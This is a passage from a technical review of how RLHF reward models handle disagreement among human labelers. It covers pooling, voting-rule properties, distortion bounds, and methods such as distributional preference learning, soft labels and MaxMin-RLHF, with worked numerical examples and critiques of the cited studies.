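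The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, although the abstract presents the full 13.2 points as the shift caused by filtering. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be permissive. But it could also reflect a difference in values. People who think many borderline requests are harmless will tend to give more varied ratings within a theme, and filtering them out as inconsistent would remove that difference from the data.

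The 18.6% figure is poor evidence of how many harm labels are meaningless. It shows that a seemingly neutral filter can change which prompts count as harmful. The researchers say it is unknown whether such filtering would improve a reward model. The reactor prompts and the repeated greetings are better evidence for their main argument, which is that some labels have no stable preference behind them and no method of combining labels can recover one.

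### When several answers are acceptable

Chua and colleagues question the assumption that one response must be better than the other. For example, both 1957 and 1963 are defensible answers to the question of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and it formed Malaysia with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963. A labeler who has to choose between the two will reject a defensible answer.

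Chua and colleagues recruited 20 Malaysians from several ethnic groups and regions. Each of 107 prompts on local, value-laden topics went to three participants, who marked each of three responses as acceptable or not and briefly explained why. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants. Chua and colleagues call the runners-up a "hidden consensus" that a system with a single winner would discard.

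That 79% is almost exactly what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 65%. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a given response would have won a majority 72% of the time, and at least two of the three responses would have done so on 80% of prompts. The 79% therefore reflects how readily participants accepted responses, and does not show that they agreed about particular ones.

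The written explanations are stronger evidence, because some of the discarded responses had coherent local or practical reasons behind them. The design also shows that comparisons can hide disagreement, since a person who accepts both dates and a person who thinks one is wrong can make the same choice, and the dataset records them identically. But a person can accept two responses and still prefer one, and yes-or-no judgments don't record that preference as a comparison would.

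### Different beliefs about the model

Two labelers may want the same result and still disagree because they have different beliefs about how capable the model will be. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a car that drives perfectly but worse for one that might slip, so a labeler's choice depends on how well they think the trained car will drive.

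They tested this with videos from a driving simulator. One group first watched the car drive well, another watched it crash, and a third saw neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster option and a more cautious one. With 46 people in each group, those who had seen the crash favored caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. Leaving ties aside, a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the good-driving group about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. They analyzed only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary labels could be different.

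Something similar could happen with language models, although this experiment did not test it. A labeler who distrusts a model's medical knowledge may prefer the response that recommends a doctor, while one who trusts it prefers a direct answer. Each would choose the same response on a retest, so their disagreement could easily be mistaken for a difference in values. Telling labelers what the model can and can't do would be a simple way to check whether their beliefs about the model explain the disagreement.

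### Noise or information, by type of prompt

Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Xu and colleagues go further, arguing that datasets should preserve such variation for its own sake, as an expression of human pluralism. They exclude errors, meaning labels given for invalid reasons such as sloppiness or misread instructions, but concede that telling errors from variation is still hard in practice. Most reward models are trained as if disagreement were noise. Whether this assumption or Xu and colleagues' view is more accurate depends on the prompt.

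For questions with checkable answers, most disagreement about correctness is probably error. Looking up the facts will help more than collecting opinions, especially when many labelers make the same mistake. Disagreement over greetings and routine thanks is also noise, but because there is often no reason to prefer one response over the other. A team loses little by leaving such comparisons out.

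Underspecified prompts fit neither view well. The person who typed the prompt about the PostgreSQL server presumably knew what they meant, but the labelers had to guess. The labelers' disagreement tells us about the prompt, not about anyone's values, and it suggests that the model should ask for clarification.

Disagreements over style are the most common kind in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and a labeler's preference for short answers is plausibly stable. But participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their slight preferences only 58.6% of the time, so a single choice is weak evidence of a person's taste. A team would need many comparisons from the same labeler to learn that person's taste.

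Treating disagreement as information is most justified for refusals and contested moral or political questions, where people have reasons they still hold after reconsidering. Wording can also sway people's answers to these questions, so it makes sense to test several phrasings before concluding that two labelers hold different values. Prompts about technical dangers, such as the reactor prompts, need particular care because a labeler who doesn't understand the request may be reacting to the word "alarms". For those prompts, an expert's judgment is more useful than a larger sample of laypeople.

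Because the mix varies so much, a single retest figure for a whole dataset would leave out most of what a team needs to know. If the 800 repeats described earlier were split evenly among five prompt types, each type would have 160. That would be enough to measure self-agreement to within about 3 points and to tell 72% from 84%.

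## What one reward model does with disagreement

Most teams train one reward model on everyone's comparisons, regardless of why labelers disagree, and keep no record of who made each one. This practice, called pooling, reduces the labelers' choices between two responses to a vote count.

### A divided group looks like one hesitant person

Take a single pair of responses, A and B, and let P be the share of choices that go to A. Let d be the gap by which the reward model scores A above B. Each choice pushes on this gap with a force equal to the predicted probability of the opposite choice, so the gap stops moving when P · (1 − σ(d)) equals (1 − P) · σ(d), which happens when σ(d) = P. Solving for d gives

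d = log [P / (1 − P)]

which is the log-odds of the pooled vote.

Now suppose A is a short answer and B explains every step. 60% of people find A a little handier and score it 2 units above B. The other 40% can't follow A and score B 6 units higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone in the larger group picks A 88% of the time, and someone in the smaller group picks B 99.8% of the time. The pooled vote and the fitted gap are

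P = 0.6 · σ(2) + 0.4 · σ(−6) ≈ 0.53

d = log [P / (1 − P)] ≈ 0.12

So the reward model puts A ahead by 0.12. It would give A the same lead for one nearly indifferent person who picked A 53% of the time. But the average of people's own scores puts B ahead by 1.2 (0.6 · 2 − 0.4 · 6 = −1.2).

Strong feelings have little effect on the vote, because nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time. If the smaller group favored B by 2 units, A would lead by 0.31. Raising that to 6 units cuts the lead to 0.12, but even an unlimited preference for B would leave A 0.11 ahead. If A's supporters favor it by 2 units and B's supporters favor B by 6, A wins the pooled vote when more than 57% of people favor it, but has the higher average only when more than 75% do.

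The average is a better guide than the vote only if a unit means the same for every person. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 6 units means a person almost never picks the lower-scoring response, but people can be that consistent about something as minor as British spelling. The example also assumes that the labelers resemble the users and that the reward model has enough data to learn this particular vote.

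### Training enlarges the lead

A lead of 0.12 sounds harmless, but training can turn it into a near-certainty. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, start from a known formula for the policy that best satisfies the training objective:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two responses, the odds of A over B are the starting odds times exp(d/β). With β = 0.05 and equal starting odds, exp(0.118/0.05) ≈ 10.6, so when the policy gives one of these two responses, it gives A about 91% of the time.

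Since exp(d) is the odds of the pooled vote, training in effect raises those odds to the power 1/β. The table shows how often the policy would choose A over B, again assuming equal starting odds.

| Pooled vote for A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 69% | 88% |
| 52.9% (the example) | 53% | 76% | 91% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

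Ouyang and colleagues used the value in the last column for InstructGPT.

Whether this is a fault depends on why people voted for B. If they did so by mistake, the enlargement would help correct for their errors. In the example, though, 40% of users would, nine times out of ten, get an answer they can't follow.

These figures assume that training reaches the best possible policy, that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, and that nobody rescales the scores. Real runs often stop before reaching that policy. The final policy also depends as much on the starting model's odds as on the vote. If the starting model were ten times more likely to write B than A, the policy in the example would choose A only 51% of the time.

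Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and found that the starting model usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability. They warn of "preference collapse", in which the policy completely fails to reflect minority preferences because the starting model already gave them almost no probability. But they note that a response's probability shrinks with every added token, so a long text is far less likely than a short one. Lopsided odds between two texts therefore don't show that an opinion has disappeared, because the policy may express it in many other texts.

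Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a term that encourages variety, so that the policy gives responses in the proportions the reward model predicts people would choose them. On Llama-2-7B with β = 1, this cut their measure of mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57, while the average response length rose from 108 to 254. But matching proportions would not help much in the example, because the policy would give A 53% of the time regardless of who was asking, and about half of the people who need B would still get A.

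### A third response can change the winner

With three or more responses, one score per response usually can't reproduce every vote. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that the fitted scores then rank the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often each one beats a randomly chosen alternative. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread equally across all pairs, and a reward model that can give any response any score.

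*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a color. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. If each person votes on each pair of colors, red gets 7 votes, blue 6 and green 2. Red therefore comes first, although three of the five people prefer blue to both other colors. Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these votes puts red 0.31 above blue, so the reward model predicts that 58% of people would choose red over blue, but only 40% did.

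Green affects the result even though it comes last. Without it, blue beats red by three votes to two. The winner thus depends on which responses the team shows its labelers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) describes an example with two equally large groups and three responses, where raising the third response's share of the samples from 2% to 4% moves the top rank from the second response to the first. The effect remains even with unlimited data. The example is deliberately close to a tie, but the effect matters for teams that refresh their labels. Each round of training changes what the policy writes, so the ranking of two responses can change even when the labelers' preferences stay the same.

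Near-duplicate responses can distort a count in the same way, but this problem has a partial remedy. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites 2025 work showing that a suitable reweighting of the Bradley-Terry loss makes it robust to such copies.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards people for misreporting their preferences. If the three people who like blue pretended to like red least, blue would come first with 6 wins, ahead of green with 5 and red with 4. Labelers paid to follow instructions have little reason to do this, but users whose ratings feed into training might.

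### Voting axioms that the fit violates

Social choice theorists study how groups can combine their preferences, and they evaluate voting rules by axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires the final ranking to put A above B if everyone prefers A to B. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, it must be the final ranking. In the color example, the majority prefers blue to red, blue to green and red to green, so the final ranking should be blue, red, green. The fitted scores violate this second axiom because they give the order red, blue, green.

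A reward model that can give any response any score violates only the majority axiom. Ge and colleagues showed that Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both axioms if the reward is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. They also assume each person's preferences are linear in those features.

A reward model can learn the opposite of a unanimous preference, as a small example shows. Suppose the model scores responses only on their number of paragraphs and number of typos. Labelers compare three responses. The first has four paragraphs and no typos, the second has two paragraphs and one typo, and the third has one paragraph and no typos. All the labelers dislike typos but care more about length, with 60% always choosing the longer response and 40% always choosing the shorter one, so every pair splits 60 to 40.

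The best-fitting scores place the three responses at equal distances, 0.27 apart. But the step from two paragraphs to four adds twice as much length as the step from one to two, so the distances can be equal only if the typo raises the score. The fitted model adds 0.18 per paragraph and 0.09 per typo. It therefore scores a response with a typo above one of equal length without it, although every labeler would choose the one without. A few labels on such pairs would not correct this if the data contained enough comparisons like the original three.

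Real reward models have far more than two features. Liu, Shi and Sun list 4,096 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, and training usually adjusts the features as well as their weights. With so much freedom, a reward model can probably satisfy most unanimous preferences in its data, but the theorem shows that the loss function does not guarantee this. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear rewards that violates both axioms less often than Bradley-Terry fitting. The paper leaves nonlinear models to future work.

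### How much average welfare can be lost

The axioms concern rankings and don't measure how much better off a different ranking would make people. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss directly in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio between the average utility of the best possible policy and that of the policy training produces. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, the best policy would give users three times as much utility on average.

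Every person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers A to B with probability σ(t · (u(A) − u(B))), where t sets how closely choices follow utilities. (The paper writes β for t, which has nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(t/2) · (1 + e^(−t)) / (1 − e^(−t))

At t = 6, this is about 3.

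The proof constructs a population whose votes split evenly between every pair of responses. At t = 6, suppose 2.9% of people get a utility of 1 from response A and 0 from any other, while everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.01 from each of the others. The first group chooses A almost every time, but the rest choose against it only 51.5% of the time, so the votes balance. No method can pick out A from these votes, even though its average utility is 0.029 and every other response averages less than 0.01.

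Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of the bound above, or about 9 at t = 6. For large t, RLHF's distortion is at least about t, twice what the best method achieves. The 60/40 example fits this framework at t = 6 if we divide the scores by 6. Response A then has an average utility of 0.2 and B has 0.4, so pooling gets half the average utility that B would give.

Adding a KL limit can make the distortion grow exponentially in t. This happens when labelers mostly compare other responses with one that the starting policy rarely produces. The scores then fit those comparisons well and the remaining pairs badly, but the policy has to choose among the responses in the remaining pairs. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether this can still happen when the compared responses come from the starting policy itself. Their construction is at least a reason to be careful with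 comparisons of responses from other models.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) does attain the lowest possible distortion. It trains a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in a head-to-head vote. In the color example, it would pick blue if the limit were loose. But in the 60/40 example it would still favor A, which wins the vote by 53 to 47, because changing how votes are counted can't recover how strongly people feel.

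All these bounds are worst cases. They assume unlimited labels, a single prompt at a time, and labelers drawn at random from the users. They also assume that a utility of 1 means the same for everyone. The bounds show that majority votes can go badly wrong, but we can't use them to estimate how much welfare an actual chatbot loses.

### What trained reward models do with disputed pairs

If a reward model learned how labelers split on every pair, it would score the two responses closer together where labelers disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested this with models based on Llama 3 8B. They trained some on the majority's choice for each pair and others on every labeler's choice, using MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the datasets they had searched for causes of disagreement. They then measured the gaps between scores on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

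Training on every labeler's choice, not just the majority's, reduced the gaps between the scores of paired responses. On MultiPref pairs where no labeler rejected the majority's choice, a Bradley-Terry model gave its preferred response an average probability of 79% after training on majority choices and 67% after training on all choices. But according to Zhang and colleagues, both kinds of model separated the responses about as widely when labelers disagreed as when they agreed.

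They also trained a model on aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2's ratings from 1 to 5. The average gap between its ratings of the two responses was 1.57 points on pairs with high agreement, 1.22 on disputed pairs and 0.86 on pairs that most labelers considered ties. The gap was thus about a fifth smaller on disputed pairs than on pairs with high agreement. When labelers strongly preferred opposite responses, however, it was 1.34, wider than for disputed pairs in general.

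The size of the gap did not help identify these fierce disputes. For every single-score model, including two large public reward models, a strongly disputed pair had a smaller gap than a pair without such a dispute between 40% and 49% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The figure could fall below 50% if nobody felt strongly about many of the other pairs.

This differs from the derivation above because a real reward model applies what it has learned from other pairs instead of fitting each pair separately. If most labelers prefer detailed answers, it may score a detailed answer much higher even on a prompt where people are evenly split. Training on majority choices makes this worse, because a three-to-one vote then looks the same in the data as a unanimous one.

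Some wide gaps on disputed pairs are also justified. If 75% of people prefer one response, four labelers will split 68% of the time, so a reward model that predicts 75% is right even when the pair counts as disputed. The test is therefore good evidence that score gaps don't reveal disputes, but weaker evidence that the gaps are wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied Anthropic's mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, where the source of the disagreement was known. They trained one reward model on each kind of comparison and a third on both. They then gave the models pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

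| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of its accuracy on helpfulness but preferred the harmful response for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. This trade-off came from combining the labelers' votes, and Anthropic had not asked them to make it. The labelers disagreed because they had different instructions, so a team could avoid the problem by recording which instructions each labeler followed. When labelers disagree because their values differ, teams rarely have a record of those values.

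### Whose opinions trained models express

If pooling favors the majority of labelers, we might expect trained models to express that majority's opinions. The best-known early test is *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys and compared their answers with the American public's. Some models had only learned to predict text, while others had also trained on human feedback.

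*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) summarizes a 2023 finding that OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched people who resembled the labelers better than they matched other groups. Xiao and colleagues cite another of the 2023 findings, that models often gave the dominant opinion a probability of over 99%, as the enlargement formula would predict. But those models are long out of date, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference labels from that of other training.

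Later measurements with the same questions show a smaller tilt. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for similarity to Democrats and 0.662 for similarity to Republicans, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) examined reward models directly. How well their scores matched people's opinions depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group. Still, the models tended to favor the same groups, with a rank correlation of 0.67. We would expect less similarity if each model had only picked up the quirks of its own labelers, although reward models often share training data and starting models.

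Other researchers find less consistency. *Population Fidelity* (2026) describes earlier work in which the groups that language models favored varied arbitrarily by model and topic.

The strongest evidence against blaming preference labels for narrowing the range of models' answers comes from models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) divides the spread of models' survey answers by the spread of people's answers, so a ratio of 1 means that they vary equally. For the Tulu models, training on demonstrations cut the ratio by 0.63, about half its original value. The preference stage that followed raised it by 0.05.

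*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) followed OLMo-2-7B through similar stages. Without a correction for calibration, further training made its answers less like those of Americans in the 2023 question set but more like those in the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. The researchers suspect that the training data suited one population better than the other.

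A model can give narrower answers and still represent what other people think. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), models with further training gave less varied answers when asked to play members of a group, but were better at estimating what share of the group held each opinion. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) measured how partisan one model's internal activity was on 84 prompts. Scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.25 before alignment training and fell within a narrow band around 0.17 afterwards. The researchers derived the measure from the model after alignment training, so the earlier scores may not mean quite the same thing.

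There is good evidence that further training narrows the opinions models express, but weak evidence that pooled comparisons cause this. A better test would be to train two policies from the same starting model, each on labels from one of two groups known to disagree, and compare both with a policy trained on the pooled labels.

### When a compromise is good enough

Developers may reply that a shared product needs a single default and can't please everyone, so they want a compromise. Shirali and colleagues partly agree, arguing that one policy for everyone makes sense when the system can't tell users apart, or when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

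Pooling can also find good compromises. In the 60/40 example, suppose the policy also writes C, a short answer with a brief explanation. The larger group scores A at 2, C at 1.5 and B at 0, while the smaller group scores B at 6, C at 5 and A at 0. C then beats A with 62% of the pooled vote, beats B with 60%, and has the highest average score. But this works only if the policy writes something like C and labelers compare it with the other answers. Some disputes, such as whether to help with a request or refuse it, may have no compromise that both sides would accept.

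A middle option can win the pooled vote even when people didn't want a compromise. Shirali and colleagues describe three equally large groups judging summaries. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the last slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary wins the pooled vote, although the long and short ones both have higher averages. A developer who cares most about the worst-off users might still choose it, since it is the only option that gives every group some benefit. But without the group that slightly prefers it, the medium summary would lose to both of the others.

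Pooling labels is harmless when disagreement comes from random error of the same kind on every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under this condition and with enough data, the fitted scores rank responses in the same order as the average of people's scores. The condition fails if some responses are harder to judge than others, for instance because their mistakes are harder to spot.

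Mild preferences are also safe to pool, because the logistic function is almost a straight line near zero. If we divide the strengths in the 60/40 example by ten, 60% of people favor A by 0.2 and 40% favor B by 0.6. The average now favors B by 0.12, and the pooled vote favors B by 0.11. The two differ much only when preferences are strong enough to make people's choices nearly certain.

The danger is greatest when a minority has much more at stake than the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and prefer to skip it by 1 unit, while the other 20% prefer to read about it by 6 units. Leaving the grant out wins 59% of the pooled vote, and at β = 0.05 the policy would almost never mention it, although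 including it is better on average. The researchers also warn that weighting people by how strongly they feel could give control to those with the most extreme preferences.

A developer can't tell from pooled comparisons which of these situations applies. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of the average scores from such data, however many comparisons it contains. To tell the situations apart, the developer must at least know which choices came from the same person.

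## Fitting reward models that keep disagreement visible

Developers have several alternatives to reducing labelers' choices to a vote count, which differ mainly in how much the developer has to know about the labelers. The method that needs the least information works even on old datasets that don't record who made each choice.

### Predicting a spread of scores

In distributional preference learning, a method from Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model gives each response a range of scores instead of a single number. In the simpler version the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and

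P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If A's mean is 1 point higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula predicts that 92% of labelers will choose A. If both standard deviations are 2, it predicts 64%.

The spread can't be determined from a single pair, because a smaller gap between the means would also explain a 64% vote. The reward model has to learn it from many comparisons, in which a response that some people love and others hate will sometimes beat good responses and sometimes lose to bad ones. A second version of the method assigns probabilities to a fixed set of possible scores, so it can represent two opposed camps, as in the 60/40 example.

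Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They computed r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from unrecorded differences between labelers or their instructions. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The method thus detected conflicting standards in the combined data, although nothing in the data marked which instructions each labeler had followed. The second version gave 0.53 for the harmlessness data alone and 0.41 for the combined data, so a team can only compare r² values from the same version.

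A team can also use the spread to make training more cautious. The researchers scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, so a response ranks high only if almost nobody would rate it badly. For a normal distribution, that score is μ − 2.33s. A response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 scores −2.7, lower than the −0.2 for a response with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

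The ordinary pooled model scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of the jailbreak prompts. The second version reduced this to 13.4% when it used the 1st percentile, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the pooled model. When the same reward model used its average scores, the rate was 32.1%, worse than the pooled model's, so all of the improvement came from using the 1st percentile instead of the average.

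Caution about divisive responses makes sense for jailbreak prompts, where the divisive response is usually the harmful one. On a contested moral question, the same caution would lead a model to choose whichever response offends the fewest people, which may be evasive.

The formula also treats the two scores as independent, although the same person judges both responses. Suppose half of labelers love short answers and half hate them. The scores for two short answers would both be widely spread, and the formula would predict a close vote between them even if everyone agreed that one contained an error.

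### Using the share of votes

If several people judge the same comparison, a team can train the reward model on the share of votes, known as a soft label, instead of the majority's choice. With p as the share who chose A and d as the gap by which the reward model scores A above B, the loss is

loss = −[p log σ(d) + (1 − p) log(1 − σ(d))]

The loss on a soft label is the average of the ordinary losses for the separate votes, so soft labels preserve how close the vote was, but not who voted for what or how strongly they felt. They also don't guarantee that the reward model will recognize disagreement on new examples, as Zhang and colleagues found when they trained on every labeler's choice.

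Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, use the votes differently. They keep the original labeler's choice and add a margin m, the amount by which the preferred response's score should exceed the other's:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m)

The margin is 1 when all ten votes agree, 0.2 when they split six to four, and 0 when they split evenly. If the two responses start with equal scores, training pushes the scores apart with a force of 0.73 for a unanimous pair and 0.5 for an evenly split one. A force of 0.5 is what any pair would get without a margin, so an evenly split pair still moves the reward model toward whichever response the original labeler happened to choose.

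Padmakumar and colleagues sampled the ten votes for each pair from Llama-3 70B, an open language model from Meta, because they thought it would cost too much to have people relabel existing datasets. For the test, three people looked at 150 pairs and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each response. On the 106 pairs whose prompts had several correct answers, the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.572 to 0.626. On the 44 pairs with a single correct answer, it barely changed (0.802 to 0.799).

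The gain is encouraging but small for a test of this size. With 106 pairs, a correlation near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.06, although testing both reward models on the same pairs makes the estimated difference between them somewhat more precise. Drawing ten samples from one model also may not match the disagreement among ten people, because the samples vary where the model is unsure, and people may disagree elsewhere. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic votes could misrepresent users.

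For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt-response pairs. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings in several ways and used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score the toxicity of the models' responses.

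| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| Use the first rater only | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. But part of the difference may come from the amount of training data, because keeping every rating leaves about three times as many ratings as keeping one per response. Raters disagreed by at least a point in about 85% of cases, so the unanimous set would contain only about 260 of the 1,761 responses. Its poor result is therefore weak evidence about the effect of disagreement.

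The better comparison is between averaging and using only the first rater, because both leave one rating per response. Averaging performed much better, which shows that the extra ratings contained useful information. But averaging also merges opinions, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment therefore supports using everyone's ratings more than it supports preserving their disagreement.

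The rating scale mattered too. Training on the five-point ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for a three-point version and 0.198 for a binary one. The binary version dropped all neutral ratings, so it again had less data.

### Giving each group its own score

When votes split 60–40, a team can't tell whether the same 40% of people lose every time unless it records which choices came from the same labeler. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses this record to sort labelers into groups by how they choose.

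The team chooses a number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. It assigns every labeler to the reward model that best predicts all of that person's choices, refits each reward model on its own labelers, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Suppose one reward model gives each of a labeler's choices a probability of 60% and another gives each 40%. One choice favors the first reward model by only 1.5 to 1, but ten choices favor it by 58 to 1.

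To protect the worst-off group, the algorithm finds the group whose reward model gives the current policy the lowest average score at each training step. It then updates the policy to raise that score, with the usual KL penalty.

Chakraborty and colleagues justify the method with what they call an impossibility result. They compare the pooled policy with the best policy for a particular group, and measure how much worse the pooled one is by that group's own reward, including the KL penalty. Under their assumptions, which include a linear reward,

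gap ≥ C · ε(1 − η) / β²

where η is the group's share of the population, ε measures how much more distinctive its preferences are than those of the other groups, β is the strength of the KL penalty and C depends on the model. If one of two groups is four times as large as the other, the bound is four times higher for the smaller group. (The outline of the proof seems to yield the square of ε(1 − η), which is a smaller number but leads to the same conclusion.) The theorem shows that pooling can't give every group its ideal policy. No other single policy can do that either when the groups' ideal policies differ, so the result is a reason to ask how a compromise treats each group, and doesn't by itself favor protecting the worst-off.

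Pooling labels from groups that disagree can fail a minority without anyone noticing. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play labelers from two groups with different tastes and trained one reward model on the pooled choices. With equal numbers from each group, the reward model predicted the first group's choices 66.8% of the time and the second group's 70.4%. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, it predicted the first group's choices 71.6% of the time and the second group's 42.0%, which is worse than guessing.

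On a test set with the same ten-to-one mix, this reward model would score about 69%. The model trained on equal groups scored the same on an even mix, so a team that looked only at overall accuracy would not notice a problem.

MaxMin-RLHF sorted all the simulated labelers into the correct groups after four rounds. On one dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge, its policy beat the starting model 57.5% of the time by the first group's standards and 60.0% by the second's. A policy trained on pooled choices, with the groups mixed ten to one, won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. However, MaxMin-RLHF seems to have learned from an even mix of labelers, so it is fairer to compare it with the pooled policy trained on equal groups, which won 56.0% and 52.0% of the time. The lower of the two groups' win rates was 0.8 to 5.5 points higher under MaxMin-RLHF than under that policy across three datasets. The test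 used only 50 prompts, so gains of this size are hard to distinguish from chance.

Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the scores don't determine who is worst off. In the Pell Grant example, low-income students prefer an answer that mentions the grant by 6 units, and other students prefer one that doesn't by 1. Suppose the low-income group's reward model scores the answer with the grant at 3 and the one without it at −3, while the other group's model scores them at −0.5 and 0.5. The lowest score is −0.5 with the grant and −3 without, so the rule includes the grant. Adding 5 to both of the low-income group's scores changes none of the predicted choices, but the lowest score is now −0.5 with the grant and 0.5 without, so the rule leaves it out. A team can set the zero point by convention, but which group the rule protects then depends on that convention.

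Someone also has to choose the groups. MaxMin-RLHF finds them from people's choices, but the team sets the number of groups in advance. If it sets two, people with a third kind of taste will be placed in one of them. Grouping by demographics is more transparent, but a single score for "women" or "conservatives" would still hide disagreement within the group. In the toxicity ratings that Ali and colleagues collected, agreement within each gender, political or ethnic group was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.33 and 0.44.

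The group that supplies the labels can change the trained model. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. In each case, the group whose ratings produced the better-scoring model had judged the original responses more harshly. Because GPT-4o-mini scored all the trained models, the results show that the groups' feedback had different effects, but not that one group's feedback was better. All three gaps were smaller than the 0.084 difference between keeping every toxicity rating and taking a majority vote.

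### What two labels from one person add

Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy should maximize the average score across types of user. They prove that only weighted averages of people's scores rank responses in the same order for every set of scores that fits the data, and they see little reason to weight people unequally. Anonymous comparisons aren't enough to determine this average, but a little information about labelers makes a better estimate possible.

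If people differ in how far they prefer A to B, the pooled vote is approximately

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ''(m) · V

where m is the average gap, V is its variance across people and σ'' is the second derivative of the logistic function. When m is positive, σ'' is negative, so disagreement pulls the vote toward 50%. Suppose half of people prefer A by 2 units and the rest are indifferent. The average gap is 1 and the variance is 1. A gets 69% of the vote, which an ordinary reward model reads as a gap of 0.80, while the corrected formula gives 1.03.

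To estimate V, a team needs pairs of comparisons labeled by the same person. Shirali and colleagues train an additional model on these pairs to predict how one person's two choices are related. For example, it might learn that people who choose the short answer to one prompt tend to choose the short answer to another. Nobody has to judge the same comparison twice, and two labels per person are enough because the model learns from many people.

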